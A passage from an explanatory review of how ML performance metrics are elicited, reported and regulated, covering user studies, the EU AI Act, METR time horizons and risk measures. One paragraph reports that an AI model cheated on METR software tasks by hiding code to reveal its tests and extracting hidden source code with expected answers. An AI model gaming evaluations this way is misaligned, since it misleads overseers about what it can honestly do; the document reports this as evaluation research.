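where hits and correct rejections are shares of all cases. The classifier with the highest score raises an alarm whenever the probability of illness is at least *t*. This is the threshold rule again, with a cost ratio of (1 − *t*)/*t*, so finding the person's metric comes down to finding her favourite threshold.

The designer needs a model that outputs probabilities, and can then make a whole family of classifiers by moving the threshold. As the threshold moves from 0 to 1, the person's score rises to a single peak at *t* and then falls. A binary search can find the peak. Take a doctor whose *t* is 12.5%, which means she considers a miss as bad as seven false alarms:

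1. The program makes classifiers with thresholds of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and asks her to compare each with its neighbour. She prefers 25% to 50%, 50% to 75% and so on, so the peak must lie below 50%. The program discards the upper half.
2. It repeats the comparisons at 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50%. She likes 12.5% better than either neighbour, which leaves the range from 0 to 25%.
3. In the next round, 12.5% is in the middle and again beats both its neighbours. The program keeps the middle half, 6.25% to 18.75%.
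4. Each further round halves the range again. The program stops when the range is narrow enough and reports its midpoint.

The number of questions is guaranteed to grow only with the logarithm of the precision required. Halving the permitted error adds one round of four comparisons, and the paper proves that no method can improve on this rate. It also proves that the method tolerates some noise in the answers and in the estimates of each classifier's performance. An extended version covers metrics that are ratios of such sums, including F1. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) also covers problems with more than two classes and metrics that trade accuracy against fairness between groups.

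These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The person must have a metric of the assumed form before the questioning starts, and answer according to it most of the time. Nothing outside the confusion matrix can matter to her, such as whether she can understand the model or which patients it misses. The proof also requires the predicted probabilities to be spread out smoothly, with no concentration of cases at a single value. The result is a cost ratio, which does not reveal her attitude to risk.

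### Ten people choose between cancer tests

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built what they describe as the first working implementation and tried it on ten people aged 25 to 28, half of whom had no knowledge of machine learning. The participants compared classifiers for breast cancer, thinking about which system they would want their own doctor to use. The program stopped once the range was narrower than five percentage points, which takes five rounds, or 20 comparisons. It then asked each person to judge 15 random pairs, without telling them of the change, and checked how often the inferred metric predicted their choice.

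Converting the inferred thresholds into cost ratios gives the following results.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | People | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 12.5% | 7 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 14.1% | 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 32.8% | 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 35.9% | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

Everybody thought a miss was worse than a false alarm, but the highest cost ratio is about 17 times the lowest. The figure of 31 is imprecise, because for those two people the search had narrowed the threshold only to between about 1.6% and 4.7%, which corresponds to a cost ratio between 20 and 63. Because the search changes the threshold in fixed steps, the cost ratios are least precise for the people who worry most about misses.

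The prediction rates seem good, and for nine people they exceed 85%, but Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline. Some random pairs were presumably so lopsided that almost anyone would have answered the same way, and a metric that used a cost ratio of 7 for everyone might have done nearly as well.

In interviews afterwards, nobody could say with full confidence how many times worse a miss was than a false alarm. The participants agreed that comparing two classifiers was easier than putting a figure on the costs. This is the study's best evidence for the method, since it suggests that asking directly for a cost ratio would have produced guesses.

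### 837 people choose between job-matching models

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, ran a much larger study with a different technique. In December 2022 they recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 837 of the 1,100 who responded. Each person chose twenty times between two imaginary models that predicted whether job applicants would be hired. A table showed ten applicants with their race (Black or White), their expertise (high or low), whether they were really hired, and what each model had predicted. The models' predictions differed for only two of the ten.

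Yokota and Nakao used the twenty choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to seven metrics. Four concerned performance: accuracy, precision, recall and specificity (the share of applicants not hired whom the model correctly rejected). The other three concerned fairness, including disparate impact, which compares the shares of Black and White applicants who the model predicts will be hired. The researchers then sorted people with similar weights into five groups.

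The two largest groups, with 377 and 368 members, made up 89% of the sample. Neither showed particular interest in the fairness metrics. On performance, the larger group favoured specificity and gave little weight to precision, while the other did the reverse. (One passage of the discussion swaps the two groups.) The remaining groups, with 41, 29 and 22 members, did have distinct views on fairness, but these differed between groups. Only the group of 22 favoured disparate impact, and the group of 41 gave it little weight.

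It is harder to say how much people really differed. Twenty choices are not many for estimating seven weights, particularly when the metrics overlap. Precision and specificity, for example, both rise when a model makes fewer false positives. When two metrics move together, overestimating the weight of one tends to mean underestimating the weight of the other, so noise alone could produce two mirror-image groups of about equal size. The study doesn't rule this out. The sample was also unusual, since 94.8% said they had built at least one machine-learning model, which is not true of most job seekers.

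The study is more persuasive in showing that someone's background did little to predict which of the two large groups they belonged to. Employees made up 45% of one group and 49% of the other, and the rest were employers. A designer who assumed that all employers want one metric and all employees another would have been wrong about many of them.

### Showing people the trade-off

People need to see their options to choose sensibly, and the usual way to show them is the ROC curve. For a diagnostic model, the curve plots recall, the share of ill people the model catches, against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Each point on the curve is one threshold, so a designer can see how much recall the model gains by allowing more false alarms. The Department of Defense recommends the ROC curve for this purpose and also mentions plots of precision against recall.

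The two plots can give quite different impressions of the same model. On a ROC curve, model A from the screening example catches 90% of the ill and flags 9% of the healthy, which looks excellent. The other plot shows that its precision is also only 9%, because it flags 891 of the 9,900 healthy people and 90 of the 100 ill ones. A nurse would learn more from the plot that shows precision.

Both displays suit specialists. Ali and colleagues showed their ten participants a flow chart and a bar chart that earlier research had found to work well for non-experts, with every count converted to a number out of 100 patients. After a few rounds, participants tended to look only at the flow chart. They asked for percentages within each class, such as the share of cancers caught, and for a description of the expense or distress each error would cause the patient. The last request matters most because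 no chart of a model's errors contains that information, and a doctor, a patient and a data scientist will each make different assumptions about it.

### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Elicitation involves asking the acquirer more questions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) instead start from an objective someone has already written down, and propose that the system should not take it literally. They consider a robot that plans its actions to maximise a reward function, which scores the places the robot passes through.

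A designer might want a robot to reach a target, keeping to dirt paths where possible and avoiding grass. She adjusts the rewards until the robot behaves well on maps of dirt and grass. In use, the robot encounters lava. She never thought about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the function exactly will cross the lava if that route is shorter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

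P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*)

Here *V* is how good the robot's behaviour on the training maps is, judged by the true reward, and *β* is how reliably the designer picks a reward that works. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that favour grass over dirt become improbable, because a designer who wanted that would have written a different reward. But the calculation gives no information about lava, because the training maps had none. The robot would have behaved the same on them however good or bad lava was, so the designer would have had no reason to write a different reward.

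The robot is cautious because it combines uncertainty about the objective with a risk-averse rule for acting on it. Uncertainty alone is not enough. Suppose the robot loses 4 points in travel on the route across lava and 8 on a detour over familiar ground, and gives equal probability to lava being worth +10, 0 or −10. Lava is worth nothing on average, so a robot that maximises the average will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. It could then lose 14 points by crossing, while the detour loses it 8 whatever lava is worth, so it takes the detour.

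In simulations, this helped prevent harmful side effects of a badly specified reward. But a robot that plans this way also avoids new terrain that is harmless or useful, and the method works only if the robot can recognise that lava is new.

The idea also applies to requirements. If a hospital wrote "80% recall" with its adult wards in mind, the figure is good evidence of what it wants in those wards but poor evidence of what it wants in the maternity unit. A designer who knew which patients the hospital had considered could ask about the others.

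### Do people have a metric to find?

Elicitation assumes that people already have a metric before anyone asks about it, and *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* calls this metric "innate". A sceptic would say that most people have never compared a missed cancer with a false alarm, and make up an answer when a researcher asks. On this view, elicitation creates a preference instead of discovering one, and a different display or order of questions might have created another.

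The ten-person study is consistent with either view. Ali and colleagues take their participants' inability to name a cost ratio as a sign that the method is useful, but people with no settled ratio would also have been unable to name one. The inferred metrics predicted later choices, which suggests that people weren't clicking at random, but those choices came minutes later, on the same screen, about the same disease. The procedure would have returned a threshold even for someone clicking at random, because every set of answers narrows the range.

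Neither user study brought people back after a month and changed the display to see whether they would arrive at the same threshold. Until somebody does, it seems safer to treat an elicited metric as a considered first answer than as a measurement. A designer can report the range as well as the midpoint, show the person what the resulting system would do to a thousand patients, and let her revise her answer. If she is still forming her preference as she answers, she can then at least take the consequences into account.

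### Whose metric counts

The mathematics of elicitation does not specify who should be the "oracle" that answers the questions. In Hiranandani's medical example it is a doctor, and for fairness it is perhaps a group of ethicists or other decision makers. According to the original paper, when a company shows two versions of a product to different users and compares their reactions, the whole population of users acts as the oracle. The participants in the cancer study answered as possible patients. These people could easily disagree, so whoever chooses the oracle has already decided much of the result.

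Averaging their answers is not neutral, because the result depends on whether the cost ratios or the thresholds are averaged. Take two people with cost ratios of 2 and 31. The average of the ratios is 16.5, which implies a threshold of about 6%. The average of their thresholds is about 18%, which implies a ratio of 4.5. The choice between the two averages changes which patients get an alarm. Yokota and Nakao also object that averaging can erase a minority's views. In their sample, nine people in ten showed no particular interest in fairness metrics, so an average would have given those metrics little weight, however much they mattered to the applicants they are supposed to protect.

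By default, designers use the acquirer's metric because the acquirer signs the contract. This has some merit, since managers answer for the whole hospital and have to consider patients whom no single nurse will meet. But managers don't respond to the alarms, and a metric that users reject may fail in practice if they start ignoring alerts. Asking users and acquirers separately, before anyone writes the specification, would at least show how much they disagree. If they disagree only about where to set the threshold, the acquirer can fix an acceptable range and let each ward choose within it. No such compromise is possible when they disagree about what counts as an error, so somebody with authority has to decide.

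## What a reported score tells buyers and users

The supplier of model A in the screening example could advertise a recall of 90% or an accuracy of 90.9%. Both figures are true for the 10,000 patients in the test, but the clinic wants to know how the model will perform on its own patients, and a patient who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct. Neither can work this out from the advertised score alone, and each needs different additional information.

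### Performance on the test

A score can be hard to interpret even as a description of the test. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app advertised with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that, as with sepsis, a program that never raised an alarm could score about as well in the general population. The news headline cited in the paper gives 99.8% as the app's accuracy in ruling out cancer, which sounds more like the share of all-clears that were correct than the share of all answers that were correct. A program that never raised an alarm would do well on that metric too.

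A buyer therefore needs to know how the supplier defined the metric, where the labels came from, which threshold the supplier used and what it counted as one case. Changing only what counted as one case lowered the AUC of Epic's second sepsis model from 0.86 to 0.62.

Chance also affects the score. Although the supplier tested model A on 10,000 patients, its recall depends only on the 100 who were ill. The model found 90 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 94% for its true recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe bootstrapping, the most common way to estimate such a range in machine learning. The designer draws many new test sets at random from the existing one and sees how much the score varies between them.

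If a supplier tries many models on the same test and reports the best result, luck will have raised the reported score. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) contains an experiment that illustrates this, though it was run for another purpose. In its artificial data, half the points are easy to classify and the labels of the other half are as random as coin flips. No model's expected accuracy on such data can be higher than about 75%, but the best of more than 10,000 models scored 78.2% on 2,000 test points. Presumably its predictions for the random half happened to match the labels more than half the time, and its accuracy on new points would fall back to about 75%.

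### Performance in the buyer's setting

To predict how many of its alarms will be right, the clinic needs to know how common the disease is among its own patients. If *π* is the share of patients who are ill, *s* the recall and *f* the share of healthy people whom the model wrongly flags, then

precision = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

For model A, *s* is 90% and *f* is about 9.1%. If both stay the same, 10,000 patients at three different clinics would produce these results:

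| Share of patients who are ill | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 908 | 1.0% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 900 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 818 | 52.4% | 90.8% |

Accuracy barely changes, because model A classifies ill and healthy patients about equally well. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, rises from one in a hundred to more than half. All three clinics could find that the brochure's accuracy figure held up and still have very different experiences with the model.

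The calculation assumes that recall and the false-alarm rate will be the same at the buyer's clinic as in the test, but they may differ. Patients there may come in earlier, when the disease is harder to detect, or the clinic may use different equipment. The score is a good guide only if the test cases resemble the buyer's, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain why this is difficult to arrange. A developer needs a very large dataset to get the right mix of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis in the test set all at once. With less data, developers often match each characteristic separately, which can leave a poor estimate for a combination such as Black women. If the data contain several photographs of the same patient, it may also be better to put them all in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the model recognises patients from its training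 data.

A trial on the buyer's own records gives the most direct evidence of how a model will perform for that buyer. At the same recall, the precision of Epic's second model differed by a factor of two between health systems, so a hospital that knew only the average could have greatly overestimated or underestimated how many false alarms it would get.

### The risk to one person

Suppose that 1% of a clinic's patients are ill and model A flags a patient. The average flagged patient has a 9% chance of being ill, but this patient may not be average. If the model gives probabilities, her predicted risk is more informative, provided that the model is calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk turn out to be ill. Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022) warn in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* that confidence scores often go unverified and are useful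 only if they are calibrated.

The average can also combine people for whom the model works very well with people for whom it is useless. In Frohnapfel and colleagues' artificial data, an accuracy of about 75% is the average of nearly 100% on half the points and 50% on the rest. A job applicant assessed by such a model could not tell from the average how accurate it is for people like her.

Many models can have about the same accuracy but make their errors on different people. Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a way to measure how much the decision about a particular person depends on which model is used. The designer trains a large set of equally accurate models and counts how many give each answer for that person. The smaller count, divided by the number of models, is the person's conflict ratio. If 110 of 200 models reject an applicant and 90 accept her, her conflict ratio is 0.45, close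 to the maximum of 0.5. The decision about her then depends largely on which of the 200 models the employer bought.

How much conflict this reveals depends on how the models differ. When Frohnapfel and colleagues trained every model on the same sample and varied only the settings, the models behaved alike even on the random points, which hid most of the conflict. They found much more of it when they trained 200 models on resampled versions of the data. They also found a similar pattern in US census survey data, using decision trees that predicted whether a person had a job.

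The conflict ratio has two weaknesses as a measure of personal risk. In these experiments, a model counted as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best. That margin is generous, so some of the disagreement may have come from worse models. Agreement between models also doesn't show that they are right. If the labels leave out sepsis that clinicians missed, 200 models trained on those labels may all fail to flag the same patient.

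Even a perfect estimate of the chance of an error does not include the error's consequences, and a supplier in another country is poorly placed to tell the patient what they would be.

### What the EU AI Act requires suppliers to declare

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for "high-risk" systems to declare their levels of accuracy and the relevant metrics. These systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and education, and products such as medical devices that need a third-party safety assessment. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists this duty alongside requirements that the systems "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their life.

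The provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, reports its performance to the deployer, who uses it. In the sepsis case, the provider would be the software company and the deployer the hospital. *Recital 74*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's website, urges providers to communicate performance clearly, without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, listing and justifying their metrics. Neither the performance report nor the technical documentation is addressed to the patient.

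When the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write detailed standards, it defined accuracy broadly, as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. It warned against confusing this with the share of correct answers. A provider could therefore satisfy the accuracy duty with recall, precision or another metric.

The Act requires the technical documentation to cover accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons" as well as overall. Frohnapfel and colleagues take "specific persons" to mean individuals, and recommend that providers give deployers a tool for computing conflict ratios. Under this wording, however, a provider could report only on groups, and the parallel rule for the instructions applies only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge that the Act has no criteria for selecting individuals and that their proposal goes beyond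 what it currently requires of deployers.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act partly because the standards were late. According to the National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If a sepsis alarm counts as such a product, its supplier has until then to comply.

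### What the Act leaves to the provider

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough, none of which the Act settles. They call these choices "techno-normative" because each makes a judgement about acceptable harm part of a technical procedure.

The provider chooses the metric. The developer of a melanoma detector could penalize a miss more than a false alarm because a miss does more harm, which amounts to deciding how many false alarms count as much as one miss. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this already takes an ethical position, since it assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against a health service's efficiency.

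The provider also decides whether to merge several metrics into one. The F-score, for example, combines precision and recall, with a setting that shifts the emphasis between them. The setting's effect is non-linear, so an outsider would struggle to work out the developer's priorities. Separate figures for each metric are easier to check, but the Act explicitly requires separate figures for groups of people, not for different metrics.

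The provider selects the test data and the method for estimating uncertainty, but the Act gives more guidance on these choices and requires data suited to the system's purpose.

Finally, the provider decides what level of performance is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think a melanoma detector should outperform dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-ups of high-risk patients. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough, so the same score can be adequate in one clinic and inadequate in another.

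They expect the forthcoming standards to specify procedures and leave these judgements to providers, with enforcement agencies reviewing them afterwards. That makes the declaration less useful to a buyer such as a hospital. Two providers can both comply while one declares recall and the other an F-score, on different test sets, and the hospital cannot tell which product misses fewer patients. The duty to justify the metric is probably more valuable than the declaration, because the authorities can examine the justification and reject it.

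### The case against letting suppliers choose

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research, proposed a stricter approach. Its model was the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard and describes the tests behind the claim. A FactSheet would do the same for an AI service, covering its purpose, performance, safety, security and origins.

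Arnold and colleagues note that even within one field, developers use different loss functions and different methods for estimating performance on new data, so a supplier may choose the conditions that make its service look best. They conclude that standards, rather than suppliers, should set the metrics and the test conditions. If the definitions are precise enough for customers to reproduce the results, the industry might avoid the burden of third-party testing. Arnold and colleagues also want suppliers to report each metric separately for relevant categories of people, such as age groups.

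The FactSheets paper proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first, because compulsory outside checks might hold back an industry whose requirements were still immature. It did not measure how often suppliers pick flattering metrics, so its argument rests on incentives. The dispute over the AUC of Epic's first sepsis model shows that such choices can matter a great deal, even where nobody alleges bad faith.

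The main objection to standard metrics is that users of the same software can need different ones, as with the speaker-matching software. Turri and colleagues give the example of a military program that spots vehicles in overhead images. False alarms matter more on a short reconnaissance mission, while missed vehicles matter more in long-term surveillance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that prescribed metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work across the Act's high-risk uses.

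This difficulty remains even when a neutral party chooses the metric. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one Capabilities Index. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A software company that chose between them by overall score would therefore buy the model that scores lower on software engineering.

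The two positions are easier to reconcile for simple classifiers than they appear. Standards could require every supplier to publish hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections at several thresholds, on a test population that the standard defines. Buyers could then decide for themselves how heavily to weigh misses against false alarms. Suppliers could no longer choose the figures that make their products look best, and the reconnaissance and surveillance teams would not have to agree on a metric. This would not help with systems that write software or hold conversations, because people may not agree on what counts as an error.

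### How a definition changes METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, evaluates AI models and publishes one of the best-known scores for them, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a human. Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimates rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

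METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A model with a 16-hour horizon fails on about half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, and it doesn't mean that the model can work reliably for two working days, as a buyer might assume.

METR also calculates horizons at 80% success, which are shorter. Suppose an agent completes half of all ten-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. Its horizon is ten hours at 50% success and two hours at 80%. A programmer who can check the result quickly and rerun a failed job might reasonably use the ten-hour figure. A company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised should pay more attention to the two-hour figure, and may want a success rate far above 80%.

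How evaluators treat cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is longer if such runs count as successes rather than failures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, and METR considered none of them a reliable measure of what the model can do.

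The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest for the same model. One person may want to know what the model could achieve if it didn't cheat, and another may want to know how often it delivers honest work, but neither figure clearly answers either question. METR adds that the prompts used in an evaluation can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might see a different rate.

METR's estimates of the longest time horizons are also imprecise. Only five of the 228 tasks in its test suite are meant to take 16 hours or more, so The Decoder describes results in that range as unstable. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been real or a statistical artifact. Lee also notes that the tasks are self-contained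 and easy to verify, whereas much office work depends on other people and has goals that change along the way.

METR has since tried a metric measured in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. METR tested the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that humans spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it calls very uncertain, and gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about three hours, made no real progress. A manager deciding whether to hire a programmer would draw very different conclusions from the two metrics.

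By September 2026, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5, METR's capability testing consisted of five tasks, including a restricted version of the speedrun and a set of conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, which is a narrower question than how capable the model is. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

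A supplier can keep some control over what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. Anthropic could review and edit the summary on Opus 5.5 before METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed both arrangements, and neither shows that a company changed a finding. But a reader should know about them, just as an investor would want to know whether a company had approved its auditor's report.

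### When a score stops measuring ability

A score can keep rising after it stops being informative. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes how this happened with public benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training data, and the report on Meta's Llama 2 found similar contamination. A model trained on the test questions may reproduce memorized answers. Some gains on public leaderboards therefore reflected real ability and others familiarity with the test, and a buyer who saw only the score could not tell which.

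The article suggests several warning signs: scores suddenly approach the maximum, the leading models become almost indistinguishable, or gains on the benchmark stop matching results in real use. It recommends that every major evaluation have an expiry date, after which the benchmark is invalid unless somebody checks that it still measures what it should.

Replacing benchmarks seems sensible, although each replacement makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. A buyer with good records can more simply test the system on cases the supplier has never seen, as a hospital can with last year's patients. An individual choosing a chatbot would find this much harder and depends on public scores.

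### How people read the scores

Technical readers can at least ask what a metric leaves out, but Turri and colleagues point out that F1 and the AUC are hard to interpret without a background in AI. They recommend translating these metrics into plain English for the problem at hand. For model A, the translation could be "Of every 11 people we call back, about one is ill, and we miss one ill person in ten."

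*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website that grades language models on four kinds of large-scale risk, such as helping with cyberattacks. The site combines 19 benchmarks and lets visitors switch between an average and a worst-case score. The average covers several rewordings and simulated situations for each test item, while the worst case uses only the model's lowest result on each item. Across 18 models, switching to the worst case lowered scores by 14 to 37 points. Part of that drop is inevitable, because the lowest of several results can't exceed their average, but the drop varied enough between models to change the ranking of some.

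Twenty-one people explored the website and then rated statements about it from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score meant, seventeen for being able to tell whether they were looking at an average or a worst case, and only ten for understanding what the score did not represent.

The researchers used a small convenience sample and asked people whether they understood the scores without testing them, so true understanding could be lower. Still, the gap is worrying, because these participants had a website built to explain its assumptions, while a buyer usually has only a brochure. A person can know what "90% recall" means and still not realise that it leaves out the number of false alarms. Suppliers could reduce that danger by stating the most important omission next to the score, where buyers will see it before they decide.

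## The attitude to risk that a metric contains

Most advertised scores are averages, which don't show how harm is spread across cases. One system may do slight harm every time and another may do severe harm occasionally, yet their averages can be nearly the same. A buyer who compares the two by their averages treats that difference as unimportant, which is an attitude to risk.

### Three summaries of the same losses

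Suppose system A loses 10 in each of 100 cases, while system B loses nothing in 95 cases and 180 in each of the other five. The losses could be euros or minutes of delay. There are three common ways to reduce each system's losses to one number.

- The mean is the ordinary average, (1/*n*) × Σ *Lᵢ*.
- The worst case is the largest single loss: max *Lᵢ*.
- The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean over a stated worst share *α* of the cases. With *n* cases, it is the mean of the *αn* largest losses.

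| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 9 |
| Average over the worst 50% | 10 | 18 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 10 | 180 |
| Worst case | 10 | 180 |

B has the better mean, but A does better on the other three rows. All four rows are tail averages, with the mean taken over all the cases and the worst case over just one. B's five failures add up to 900, so its tail average falls to A's 10 only when the tail includes 90 of the 100 cases. Anyone who averages over a smaller tail will choose A.

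Designers usually use the mean without considering the alternatives. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, describe this choice as a tacit assumption in most of machine learning. Learning theorists call the average loss "the risk", so a designer who minimises risk in this sense ignores the spread of losses. Holland and Tanabe suggest that designers first ask what distribution of losses they want, then pick the summary that captures it. They warn that a system with the best possible average can still do very badly on a rare class of cases or in a rare catastrophe.

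Tail averages rest on very little data, here five cases out of 100. The mean has the same weakness when a few failures cause most of the harm, because it then depends on the same few cases. A sixth failure in the test would have raised B's mean to 10.8 and reversed the ranking.

### Risk-neutral in which units?

Economists describe risk attitudes with a utility function *U*(*x*), which measures how good it is for a person to end up with *x*. The person chooses the option with the highest average utility. If *U* is a straight line, only the average of *x* matters to her and she is risk-neutral. If the line bends downwards, a loss of 10 hurts her more than a gain of 10 helps, and she is risk-averse. The standard measure of how risk-averse she is at *x* is

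−*U*″(*x*) / *U*′(*x*)

*U*′ is the slope of the utility function and *U*″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope makes the measure independent of the arbitrary scale of *U*. The measure is zero for a risk-neutral person, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one.

The function *U*(*x*) = −e^(−*ax*) is convenient because its risk aversion is *a* at every *x*. If *x* is minus the loss, a manager with this utility function should prefer system A once *a* is above about 0.0012, even though the other system has the better mean. That level of risk aversion is fairly mild, since someone with *a* = 0.0012 would pay only about 6 to avoid a fair coin toss to win or lose 100.

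The designer can also build the bend into the metric. If the losses are forecast errors, many designers would average the squared errors. A's mean squared error is 100 and B's is 1,620, so A now does much better. Because the designer still takes a plain average, she is risk-neutral about squared errors, but she is risk-averse about the errors themselves. For an error of size *e*, the formula gives 1/*e*.

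Averaging is therefore risk-neutral only in the units of the metric. If a patient's harm rises faster than the hours of delay, a hospital that averages hours will give too little weight to long delays. If the hospital could measure harm in units of utility, the mean would be the right summary for anyone who accepts expected utility as a guide to choice, but nobody has such a scale for most applications. Designers can approximate one by raising the penalty for severe outcomes until the system behaves acceptably, but the adjusted penalties may produce strange choices in situations the designers didn't check.

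### Conditions for a sensible risk measure

Roboticists have adapted a set of conditions from finance to decide which summaries of uncertain costs are reasonable. The idea is easiest to follow with an imaginary agency that certifies robots. Before a robot goes into service, its owner must pay a deposit to cover the costs it might cause, all expressed in money. The size of the deposit is the agency's measure of the robot's risk, and it should satisfy six conditions:

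- *Monotonicity.* If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- *Translation invariance.* A certain extra cost of €100 raises the deposit by exactly €100.
- *Positive homogeneity.* If all the costs double, so does the deposit.
- *Subadditivity.* The deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.
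- *Comonotone additivity.* If the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, neither offsets the other, and the joint deposit equals the sum.
- *Law invariance.* Two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

These conditions exclude some popular measures, including the mean cost plus the variance, which engineers often use to penalise spread. A robot that costs either 0 or 4, with equal probability, has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, for a total of 6. A second robot that always costs 4 has a mean of 4 and no variance, for a total of 4. Under this measure, the agency would demand a larger deposit for the first robot, although it never costs more than the second and half the time costs nothing.

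Value at risk, long a standard measure in banking, is the smallest amount that losses exceed in no more than a stated share of cases. System B causes a loss in exactly 5% of cases, so its value at risk at 5% is zero, and the agency would ask for no deposit. If the owner runs two independent copies of B, the chance that at least one fails is 9.75%, and value at risk rises from zero to 180, which breaks subadditivity. The tail average meets all six conditions, and the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has adopted it in place of value at risk for market risk.

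The mean and the worst case also meet all six. The objection to using them as defaults for robots is practical. In a mean, thousands of uneventful journeys can offset a crash, so a passenger would not be reassured to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average. Any car that leaves the garage might crash, so a car that minimised its worst case would never leave. Sometimes the worst case cannot rank the options at all. In an example from Holland and Tanabe, someone has to estimate the mean of a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the largest possible squared error is infinite whatever estimate she picks.

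A tail average avoids both extremes, but someone still has to choose the share *α*, and the conditions don't indicate which value to use. One proposal is to infer it from how people judge risks in the application, but this has the same difficulties as metric elicitation.

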